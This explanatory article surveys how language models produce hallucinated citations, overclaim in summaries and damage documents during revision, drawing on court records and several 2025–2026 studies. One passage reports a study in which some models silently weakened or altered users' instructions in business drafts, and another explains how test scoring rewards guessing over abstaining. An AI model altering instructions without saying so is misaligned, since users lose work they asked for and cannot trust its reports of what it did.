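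Charlotin's list counts court decisions rather than individual references. He includes a case when the court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out cases where an opponent merely alleged it. Hallucinated material includes false quotations and invented arguments as well as nonexistent rulings. Relying on courts makes false alarms rare, but the list misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge chose not to mention.

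One entry describes a failed correction. In *N.E.W. Credit Union v. Mehlhorn*, a 2024 Wisconsin appeal, the credit union pointed out that Mehlhorn's brief cited cases that didn't exist and suggested that Mehlhorn, who had no lawyer, had used an AI program. Her reply brief didn't address this. It cited eight new cases, four of which the court could not find.

The quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools are largely responsible. That may be right, but the figures also reflect delays. The list grew by 1,622 cases in eleven months, while the four quarters total only 1,390, so more than 200 of the additions must be older decisions added late. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Courts also need time to rule,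 so a decision from October may concern a brief filed in spring. Lawyers who have read about the sanctions may also be checking more. If the decline continues for another year, these objections will be much weaker.

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, which is reasonable given how many documents courts receive. In science, too, even the estimate by Zhao and colleagues leaves well over 99% of references sound in three of the four collections. For somebody drafting with a chatbot, though, a better guide is how often the models get references wrong, because the average over all documents is lowered by papers written without AI and by authors who caught and removed bad references.

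### How a model completes a reference

References are among the most regular kinds of text that a model trains on, with names first, then a year, a title, a journal or conference, and perhaps page numbers. The model learns this order thoroughly, along with which parts tend to occur together, such as the names that appear in articles about a subject and the conferences on it.

Because the model writes a reference token by token, like any other text, the probability of the whole is a product:

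$$P(\text{reference}) = P(\text{authors}) \times P(\text{year} \mid \text{authors}) \times P(\text{title} \mid \text{authors, year}) \times \dots$$

Every factor can be high although the complete combination has never occurred.

Denny and colleagues reproduce a fabricated reference from a 2025 paper. It lists "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" as a 2020 SIGCSE symposium paper by Andrew Luxton-Reilly. No such paper exists, and no paper in that volume begins on the page given. But the symposium is real, and the title sounds like many that its participants have written. Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher in the field and co-wrote the study that reported the fake.

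A model that has learned something about the right paper can still produce a wrong title most of the time. Suppose it gives the true title a probability of 5% and spreads the remaining 95% evenly over a thousand plausible invented titles. The true title is then more than fifty times as likely as any one of the others. But if the software picks a title in proportion to the probabilities, it will choose an invented one 19 times out of 20.

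If models fill gaps with typical parts, well-known names should turn up too often. Zhao and colleagues found this on arXiv. Many authors in hallucinated references matched no real person, but those who did had published 69% more papers than authors in comparable real references. One of the mixed references that Denny and colleagues found credits a real paper to three prominent scholars who had nothing to do with it and had published nothing together that year. An editor who recognises the names in a false reference is likely to find it more convincing.

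Rare facts are the hardest for a model to reproduce correctly because they appear least often in its training text. A famous medical paper may have thousands of citations, which repeat the same names, year and journal together and make that combination far more probable than any other. A paper that nobody has cited may appear once, if at all. The model also cannot work out the missing details from general knowledge, because no rule predicts an article's first page number from its subject in the way that grammar predicts the plural of an unfamiliar noun.

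Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this into a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using birthdays as their example of facts without a pattern. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning resembles a method for estimating unseen species, in which finding many species only once implies that many others haven't been found at all. Likewise, a large share of facts seen once implies a large share never seen, and a model that answers every question has to make those up.

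### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from answering "I don't know." Most of the tests that companies use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know." If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses produces about 70 false statements but scores about 30, so it ranks above a model that always abstains, which produces no false statements and scores 0.

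The result changes if wrong answers cost something. With confidence $c$ and a penalty of $k$ points for a wrong answer, the average score for a guess is

$$c - (1-c)\,k$$

At 30% confidence and a penalty of a quarter of a point, a guess still scores 0.125 on average. The average falls to zero when the penalty $k$ satisfies $0.3 = 0.7k$, which gives 3/7 of a point, or about 0.43. With any larger penalty the model scores better by abstaining, and at a full point a guess loses 0.4 on average. In general, guessing at confidence $c$ is worse than abstaining once the penalty exceeds $c/(1-c)$, so an answer that is 90% likely to be right is worth giving until the penalty reaches nine points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question and setting the penalty to match, so that a test can reward a model for abstaining when its confidence is too low.

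Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't require every habit to come directly from a test. Companies choose between versions of a model partly by test scores, so a version that guesses more will tend to be chosen even if nobody intended to reward guessing. A few special tests for hallucination won't offset that while the main ones still reward lucky guesses. Test scores need not determine how a model behaves in a long draft, though, since the tests consist mostly of short questions with known answers, and a company can also train its model on examples in which the right response is to leave a reference out.

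The argument that test scoring encourages models to guess is convincing, but it leaves open how much of the problem would remain if every test changed its scoring. A penalty for wrong answers also won't stop a model from giving a wrong answer when its confidence is high. Evidence from references produced with web search suggests that current models do abstain at least some of the time.

### Tests with and without search

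Most published tests had models produce references from memory. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of references were hallucinated. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, summarise findings with a similar range of 14% to 95%, including one comparison of 13 models. One early study found 18% to 55% for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The rates vary widely partly because the studies differ in subject, prompts and definition of an error. These figures are for output that nobody had checked, which is one reason they are much higher than those for published papers.

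Search should help, because the model can copy the details from a web page instead of composing them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They chose 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. For each paper, they gave the model the title and one or two authors and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. They compared up to nine details per entry, such as the year, page numbers and DOI, with the publishers' records. An entry for a preprint counted as correct even if a journal version existed.

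The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every detail. If errors had fallen at random, only about 23% of the entries would have been free of them, so the errors cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch describe some entries in which only one detail is wrong and others in which the authors, year and journal are all wrong because the model has described a different publication.

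The models fabricated less than the low share of fully correct entries might suggest. They left 10.1% of all details blank, made up 1.8%, and took another 1.0% from the wrong work. Fewer than a quarter of the entries can have contained a detail that was made up or taken from the wrong work. The models left details blank more than five times as often as they made them up, which is some evidence against a strong form of the guessing argument, although a blank may only mean that the search results didn't show the DOI. Of the three models, Claude omitted the most details and GPT-5 fabricated the most. If the tendency to guess varies this much between companies, training can probably reduce it.

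Familiar papers were much easier than obscure or new ones:

| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Seldom cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The pattern is consistent with this, and so are the results for 49 entries where GPT-5 didn't search. It still got 85.1% of the details right, and 48 of those papers were highly cited. But famous papers are also easier to find on the web, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of memory and search. One of their own checks suggests that search affects accuracy. Among the artificial intelligence papers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although both groups were too recent for it to remember. The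 2026 papers were presumably harder to find.

This test is also easier than real drafting in that every request named a paper that exists. It measures whether a model can describe a known work, not whether it will invent one to support a sentence. It also stopped after one reply, so it can't show whether accurate references stay accurate when a model later revises the text around them.

Legal research tools retrieve documents before answering, but they also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for these tools. The article's rates include false or unsupported answers, including misreadings of genuine cases, so they don't measure how often the tools invented citations.

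The evidence on the models of late 2026 is indirect. The fall in court cases and reports from experienced users are both consistent with an improvement, but neither gives an error rate. The estimates by Zhao and colleagues were still rising when their data ended in 2025, although models with search were widely available by then. Zhao and colleagues suggest that search may even have contributed, since the steepest rise came around the time chatbots began to find and insert references automatically. People also use a more accurate tool more often and check it less, so better models don't necessarily mean fewer false references in print.

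### A false finding about a real paper

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written. The summary included a false claim that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*).

The real study, published in 2018 with Kirsten Jack, used poetry workshops to explore what people in two community groups knew and thought about environmental change. One group supported people with mental health needs in Manchester, and the other worked with refugees and asylum seekers in Bristol. The researchers analysed the poems but didn't measure memory, and the 27% figure isn't in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year.

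None of the large counts would include this error, because the paper exists and a reference to it would match every database. The sentence citing the paper is false, but the percentage makes it look like a measured result. The same process that completes a reference can produce such a sentence, since summaries of studies very often report that one thing improved another by some percentage. That pattern is wrong for a small qualitative study.

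Illingworth writes that chatbots have almost stopped giving him references to works that don't exist. He now sees overclaiming, in which a summary of a real source claims more than the source does, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models. In one part of it, AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations. The study's newer models generally did worse than the older ones, though the Claude models stayed close to the original texts.

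One person's experience can't establish a trend, but Zhao and colleagues also consider real citations that don't support the claim more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. Such errors are also harder to correct in a draft. A writer can delete an invented reference, but if a real paper doesn't contain the 27%, the writer has to read the paper, decide what it does support, and rewrite the sentence and any later ones that build on the figure.

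## What a revision does to the rest of the document

The published cases rarely show whether a chatbot damaged sound text while correcting an error. Researchers who run the revisions themselves can check this by comparing the two versions point by point. Two large experiments from 2026 did so, one with research reports and the other with working documents such as ledgers, recipes and program code. In both, the models usually attempted the requested change, but other parts of the document got worse.

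### Research reports revised on request

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with references. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 266 research questions. Each question came with a list of experts' requirements for a good report, averaging between 13 and 26 items depending on the collection. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each report and scored every requirement 0 if missed, 0.5 if partly met and 1 if fully met.

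The agent then received one revision request. A content request asked it to address one requirement that the report had not fully met, and a model worded the request as a user might. One such request asked for a passage on how small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones. A format request concerned only presentation, such as adding a glossary. Two of the researchers read 50 format requests and found that none called for a change in content, so anything a report lost after such a request was an unintended side effect.

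Chen and colleagues measured each revision in two ways. The incorporation rate is the share of requested changes that the revision carries out. If $T$ is the set of requirements in the request, and $s_i'$ is the score of requirement $i$ after the revision, then

$$\text{incorporation rate} = \frac{|\{i \in T : s_i' = 1\}|}{|T|}$$

For format requests, a model simply judged whether the revision had followed the request. The break rate is the share of previously satisfied requirements that the revision makes worse. With $s_i$ as the score before the revision,

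$$\text{break rate} = \frac{|\{i : s_i > 0 \text{ and } s_i' < s_i\}|}{|\{i : s_i > 0\}|}$$

A requirement enters this count even if the first report met it only partly.

On average the agents carried out more than 90% of the requested changes. They also broke 31% of the previously satisfied requirements after a content request and 21% after a format request. (The paper's summary gives a range of 16% to 28%, which averages each agent's results over these two kinds of request and a third, described below.)

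| Agent | Content requests carried out | Broken by content requests | Format requests carried out | Broken by format requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (GPT-4.1-mini) | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% |
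| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% |

If a report satisfies 20 requirements and the user asks for one more, a successful revision at a break rate of 25% adds the missing point but makes five others worse. Four of the five agents had higher break rates than this after content requests. A user who checks only the new passage will not notice the damage.

A requirement counts as broken even if it only slips from fully to partly met. Chen and colleagues also measured coverage, the weighted share of all requirements that a report meets. After a content request, the coverage of OpenAI's agent fell by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the collection of questions. It would have fallen by roughly 13 to 20 points if every break had been a complete loss and the revision had gained nothing elsewhere. DR Tulu's coverage rose slightly on two of the three collections. Many breaks must therefore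 have been partial, or the revisions met some other requirements by accident.

This makes the result less alarming for someone who wants a good report, but not for someone who has already checked the first version, because the revision replaced checked material with unchecked material.

The breaks seem to be real. Two of the researchers reread the reports to check 30 requirements that the judging model had marked as satisfied before a revision and broken after it. They agreed with 95% of its judgements on the first versions and 97% on the revised ones. Since they looked only at breaks the model had reported, they couldn't tell how many it had missed.

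In one published example, a user asked a chatbot only to vary the sentence length in an article about Palantir, an American software company. The new version had shorter sentences, but it had lost a paragraph, including the point that early revenue came mainly from government contracts. It also described Palantir's software as linking financial records and travel logs, which the original passage hadn't mentioned.

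### What happens to the references

Citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, generally fell after revisions. OpenAI's agent started between 64% and 80% and lost 10 to 17 points after a content request and 9 to 20 points after a format request, which shouldn't affect sources. DR Tulu lost only 4 to 6 points after content requests. Chen and colleagues left Tongyi's agent out of this comparison because it wasn't trained to produce citations.

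An average first report from OpenAI's agent contained about 29 cited claims, and the sources supported about 21 of them. After a content request, the average report had 23 cited claims, and the sources supported only about 11. Many accurate references in these reports did not survive revision, a question that Rao and Callison-Burch's test of single replies had left open.

Sonar's reports lost the most references when the request was vaguest. In a third condition, the agents' only instruction was to reflect on the report and revise it. Afterward, 68% of Sonar's reports had no citations, compared with 21% after a format request. A writer would notice if every reference vanished, so this failure is less dangerous than it looks in the averages. A citation that stays in place while the claim beside it changes is harder to catch.

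When the agents had no specific request to satisfy, they disturbed less of the document, and the break rate averaged about 13%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific target leads an agent to edit more aggressively.

Another of their examples suggests a different explanation for some of the damage. A report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed 34 sources. After a request for more detail about one model's strengths, the revised report listed 20, with different pages at the top of the list and no citations in the text of the opening section. This looks more like a new report based on new research than an edit of the old one. If agents often work this way, the break rate partly measures how much two separately written reports on the same question differ. An ordinary chatbot that is given the draft and has no reason to search again might preserve more of it. Chen and colleagues say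 the causes are not yet fully understood.

### Earlier fixes are not safe

For 75 of the questions, the experiment ran for four turns, consisting of a first report and three revisions. The agent received a new content request at each turn and consistently satisfied the newest one about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of all requests so far that the report still satisfied. For Sonar, this share fell from 90% at the second turn to 66% at the fourth.

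A rough calculation shows what that implies. Suppose Sonar carries out 90% of each turn's requests, and every later revision preserves a share $r$ of the earlier fixes. By the fourth turn, the newest fix has faced no later revision, the one before it has faced one, and the oldest has faced two. The share of requests still satisfied is then

$$0.9 \times \frac{1 + r + r^2}{3} = 0.66$$

which gives $r \approx 0.70$. Each revision would have undone about 30% of the earlier fixes, close to the 34% of satisfied requirements that Sonar broke in general. On this estimate, a passage that the user had specifically asked for was hardly safer than any other.

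The earlier requests were still in the input, so the software had not dropped the user's messages, though a summary inside the system could still have lost something. Perplexity reveals little about how its agent handles that input. But the result is what one would expect if the agent produces each new version from the whole transcript and nothing marks an earlier request as settled.

Over several turns, the agents fell well short of a perfect reviser that makes every requested change and breaks nothing. By the fourth turn, the gap in coverage ranged from 9 points for OpenAI's agent to 26 for Sonar. The average break rate for OpenAI's agent, LangChain's and DR Tulu did fall over the turns, from 33% to 21%.

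Several requests in one message did less harm than a single request. This is partly because three corrections sent together put the text through one revision instead of three. The break rate per revision also fell as the number of requests rose, and the agents still carried out nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that agents edit less disruptively when they have more points to fix, but they don't explain why.

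All five agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Chen and colleagues tested the larger o3-deep-research on ten questions and found break rates of 19% after content requests and 8% after format requests. Ten questions are too few for a firm comparison, but a 19% break rate is still harmful. Structured edit plans and a separate revising model also lowered the break rate in this experiment but did not eliminate breaks.

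### Edits that should cancel out

To judge a revised document, someone normally has to decide what a perfect revision would look like. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by asking for an edit and then for its reverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. It then receives those files with an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference from the original counts as damage.

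If $s$ is the original document and $M$ is the model, one round trip produces

$$\hat{s} = M(M(s,\ \text{edit}),\ \text{reverse edit})$$

The next round trip starts from $\hat{s}$, with whatever errors it contains. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, software compares the result with the original and gives a reconstruction score between 0 and 100%.

The comparison focuses on content. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison for each of 52 fields, from accounting and crystallography to fiction, and named their test DELEGATE-52. They used real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need, as often happens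 when somebody uploads a whole folder.

A paper dated April 2026 reports tests of 19 models. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of document content over 20 interactions. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 20, if losses compounded evenly | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
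| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

The third column shows the forecast score if every round trip preserves the same share of what remains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is $0.968^{10} \approx 0.72$. Its measured score was nine points higher, and the other models also scored above their forecasts.

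One reason may be that some documents are much easier than others. If four documents in five survived every round trip intact and the fifth kept only 84% of its content each time, the average after one round trip would be 96.8%, which is Gemini's score. After ten, the four would still be intact and the fifth would be down to about 17%, for an average of 83.5%. The average would fall more slowly than the forecast because most of the documents would lose nothing.

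Models also preserve more of a document when the edits repeat. Most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so the later round trips (an edit followed by its reverse) repeated earlier ones. In a separate trial on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated the same round trip ten times, but only 66.9% when the edits varied. A writer who asks for a shorter introduction, then a new source, then a different order of sections is closer to the varied condition.

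A model's early results do not reliably predict its later ones. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 interactions with four OpenAI models, the losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60%.

### A few large failures

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19%, but most of its documents stayed in fairly good condition while a minority lost about half their content. Laban and colleagues called a round trip a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. Within 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini's runs had at least one critical failure, and these failures accounted for 86% of all the content it lost. That works out to about 50 points per affected run. The same calculation gives a similar loss for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4.

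This pattern differs from the steady accumulation of errors that a fixed chance of miscopying each token would produce. Such copying errors occur, but they explain only a small part of these results. A more typical failure would be that the model loses or misplaces a whole category of entries when it reorganises a file. Because of this pattern, a user can make several successful revisions, stop checking, and then make one that damages the document. After two interactions, only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had had a critical failure.

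Stronger models leave damage that is harder to see. Where the researchers could count the separate items in a document, missing items accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they accounted for only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from items that were still there but wrong. Readers are more likely to notice that a document has shrunk by a third than that it has the right number of entries but several false amounts.

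This damage occurred without any context loss. Every step was a fresh session in which the model received only the current files and one complete instruction, so no earlier correction or standing instruction could be lost. The input was also far smaller than the context windows of the leading models.

Document length made a large difference even within the context window. Laban and colleagues cut list-like documents from five fields down to several sizes and gave them to GPT 5.4. After 20 interactions, documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) scored 91.4%, and documents of about 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) scored 59.9%. The gap was only seven points after the first two interactions, so a short trial would have made length look much less important. Removing the unneeded files from the main test raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

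### Why code survives better than prose

Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly over 20 interactions. Python was the only field in which most models reached 98%, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready to work in a field unsupervised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in 11 of the 52 fields.

They connect this with earlier findings that models do best in fields where software can check the answer, because companies can train them on automatic feedback. A program either runs or fails, but a changed date in a paragraph causes no such failure. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, files from science and engineering kept 97.3% of their content on average, and everyday documents kept 89.9%. Repetitive documents kept more of their content, and documents with more ordinary prose kept less. The effects were modest and come from one model.

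The 25% figure is therefore a poor forecast for an article, and could be too high or too low. Articles are mostly prose, which should make them harder than the average document in the test. But most corrections to an article are small, while the test's edits deliberately rearranged whole documents. GPT 5.2 did slightly better on edits to individual words or passages than on those that required splitting, merging or sorting the material into categories. Changing one surname is a much smaller task than dividing accounts by category, but a chatbot that responds with a full rewrite still has to reproduce everything else.

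Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* warns readers against several other conclusions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville all work at Microsoft Research, and their paper had attracted much discussion. The note describes the experiment as a stress test that does not measure overall ability, success at a task or what users get out of the work. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and at less than 1% on average for Python. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight.

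The point about measurement is sound. A model could make the first edit badly, but in a way that is easy to reverse, and still score highly, so the score measures little besides preservation. The claim about commercial systems is harder to assess, because Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for them. Basic file-editing tools did not help in the experiment, but according to the note, the set-up was much simpler than a system built for a particular job.

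The method also excludes some of the most common requests writers make. "Make this more readable" cannot be reversed, because no instruction could recover the exact original wording. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using essays people wrote in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. They gave models the essays with feedback from human experts, then compared the models' revisions with those the human writers had made. Even when the instruction allowed only grammar edits, the models significantly altered the meaning of the text. The human writers made smaller changes that varied in direction, while the models shifted many different essays in the same direction.

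Their evidence comes from comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software calculates from a text to represent its meaning. Embeddings depend on wording as well as content, so part of the shift may be a change of style. A serious factual error can also leave them almost unchanged. When Laban and colleagues tried embeddings on their own documents, badly damaged versions often had embeddings close to those of the originals. The essay study is good evidence that a light polish can change what a piece seems to argue, but it doesn't measure how many false statements the polish introduced.

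### Later models and office files

The scores of OpenAI's models on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Models released since then will presumably lose less, so the scores in the table shouldn't be read as current.

A more recent test, OfficeEditBench, consists of 170 tasks that involve editing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. To pass a task, a product has to make every required change and leave everything else as it was. Wu and Wu (2026), who built the test, recorded the results of three AI products as they stood on 26 September 2026 in *The Last Mile Is the File*: OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, and the assistants WorkBuddy and Doubao.

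On the 50 easy tasks, each a small change to one file, Codex made every requested change correctly but passed only 42 tasks. In each of the other eight, a worksheet that was hidden in the original file was visible in the edited one. Nobody asked for that change, but it would do no harm in most offices.

The 70 medium tasks were closer to ordinary business editing. Codex passed 44 of them, WorkBuddy 37 and Doubao 35. Codex got all the required content right in 49 files, but five of those, about one in ten, failed a strict automatic check because something else had changed. WorkBuddy got it all right in 45 files, and eight of those, about one in six, failed for the same reason.

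Two of WorkBuddy's failures could easily occur in an article. In one, it correctly changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped an existing condition that required a compliant invoice. A reviewer who checked only the deadline would have missed the change in the obligation. In the other, it updated a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay described as on time in the summary. A targeted edit would have kept the invoice condition but would not have corrected the summary.

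No product passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. This overstates the failure, because one missed check fails the whole task, and Codex still averaged 51 points out of 100 for partial success. No product made all the required changes in any hard task, so preservation was not the only obstacle. The checks can also be too strict. In one medium task, the software rejected a figure from Codex that was more precise than the expected rounded answer. Wu and Wu have not compared the verdicts with human judgement, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often an editor would object.

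A chatbot may also depart from an instruction without mentioning it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 ordinary business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instruction in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The test measures whether a draft follows its instructions, so these rates can't be compared with the break rates above. But they show that the newest models can still make changes that a user would discover only by reading the text.

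### When the correction is a deletion

The right response to a hallucinated citation is often to delete it, along with any claim that depended on it. Some evidence suggests that models delete too little, though it comes from programming. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared fixes by five models with fixes by human developers for the same faults in real software. On 197 problems that all five models had solved according to the usual tests, the models left an average of 28% to 35% of the lines per problem that the developer had deleted. The best of the five was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

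The models had usually found the right file. In 29% of the fixes that passed the tests, a model kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it. Similarly, a chatbot revising an article might respond to a complaint about the sentence on Halvorsen's earplugs by adding that the finding is preliminary, while leaving the invented study in place.

A developer's fix isn't the only valid one, and some of the retained code may have been harmless, so Ebrahimi and colleagues built a second test from 200 real changes that only deleted code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 74%, and the weakest of the 12 models in 18%. When Claude failed, it usually left some of the unwanted code in place, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually removed all of it but then deleted or changed something else.

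A firmer instruction to delete made almost no difference. Every model that was told exactly which lines to remove did better, and Claude's success rate rose to 97.7%, though on a slightly smaller set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5%, because it kept changing code outside the marked lines. The models seem to have understood that they should delete something, but they had trouble finding where the deletion should end, and sometimes stopping there.

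Training may explain part of this. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion examples to one small model's training material, making up 0.7% of it, the share of tasks with incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. Successful edits accounted for about half of that drop, and the rest were new failures in which the model removed the target but damaged something else.

These rates shouldn't be applied to articles. The 200 tasks were the hardest of about 79,000 candidates, and each required deletions in at least three separate places. A false reference in an article may be easier to remove because it can be confined to a single, clearly bounded sentence. But mistakes in revising prose are harder to detect. If a programmer deletes a function that the rest of the program still needs, the program will often crash. Deleting the 40 minutes of sleep from the hospital paragraph can leave "a gain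 of that size" referring to nothing, without triggering an error.

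## Why a rejected or replaced fact keeps coming back

The models in DELEGATE-52 damaged documents even though every request came in a fresh session, with no earlier messages to mislead them. An ordinary chat also contains every fact the user has rejected or replaced. Several research teams have measured the effect of this history by giving models the same task in different conversations. They mostly used code, database queries and arithmetic, because software can check the answers.

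### Early guesses that stay

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One of the originals is a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay needs to end up with 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the melting might come up only in the last message. A model that has already answered by then will probably have given three hours, and it has to replace that answer.

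Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models. On average, models lost 39% of their score when the instruction was split across several messages. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. When the user sent the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because the split conversations also supplied everything by the end.

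In the task closest to article writing, models had to write a summary with citations from about twenty documents that arrived over several messages. GPT-4.1's score for coverage and correct attribution halved, from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, but the score for o3, another OpenAI model, fell only from 30.7 to 26.5. In summaries from the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to documents from the latest message and 8% to documents from the second or third message. Even at the first turn, 4% of citations pointed to documents the user had never supplied.

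Splitting the instructions mainly made the results less consistent. The models' good runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Laban and colleagues trace part of the problem to early guesses. On code and arithmetic, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first offered a full solution in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. The timing wasn't random, so differences between the problems may explain some of the gap. But the length of the answers also suggests that early guesses matter. Later attempts grew longer, and even fully correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single message, possibly because the model kept pieces of earlier attempts.

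Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when the user supplied two more sentences in each message as when they had the whole document at once. The new sentences didn't make the earlier ones wrong, so the models had nothing to correct. An article written section by section may also avoid the problem until the user changes a fact that several sections share.

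Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) supports the point about ability, since training brought small models back to 92–100% of their single-message performance. Under either explanation, the wrong guess stays in the transcript.

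In these conversations, the false material came from the model's own guesses, and the user never took anything back. But after a correction, the transcript contains two statements about the same fact, and only one still holds.

### Four bags of onions or two

*Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025) was an early test of how models handle such corrections. In one of its 8,001 dialogues, a tourist asks about colleges to visit, then corrects this to parks. Several messages later, the model must say what type of attraction the tourist wants, and the right answer is parks alone. The models often failed to track such changes, and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5.

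These models are now very old, and the test didn't compare a correction with other kinds of interruption. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) improves on both points. It introduces Intent-Eval, a test with 414 tasks split roughly evenly between code, database queries, arithmetic and tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software). The main results cover eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

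Each task appears in four matched dialogues. In the purchase example, the user wants to know how much a chef spent on onions, and says in the second message that the chef bought four bags. Later messages add that a bag weighs 50 pounds and that a pound costs $1.50. In between, the dialogues differ:

- In the uninterrupted version, the user goes straight on to the weight and price. The answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300.
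- In the clarified version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters, without suggesting a different number. The answer is still $300.
- In the accepted version, the user suggests two bags and then confirms the change. The answer becomes 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150.
- In the rejected version, the user makes the same suggestion and then withdraws it with "Ignore that revision." The answer is $300 again.

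Only the model's last reply counts. A person with a notepad would find the rejected version no harder than the uninterrupted one, because they would have written "four bags" in both.

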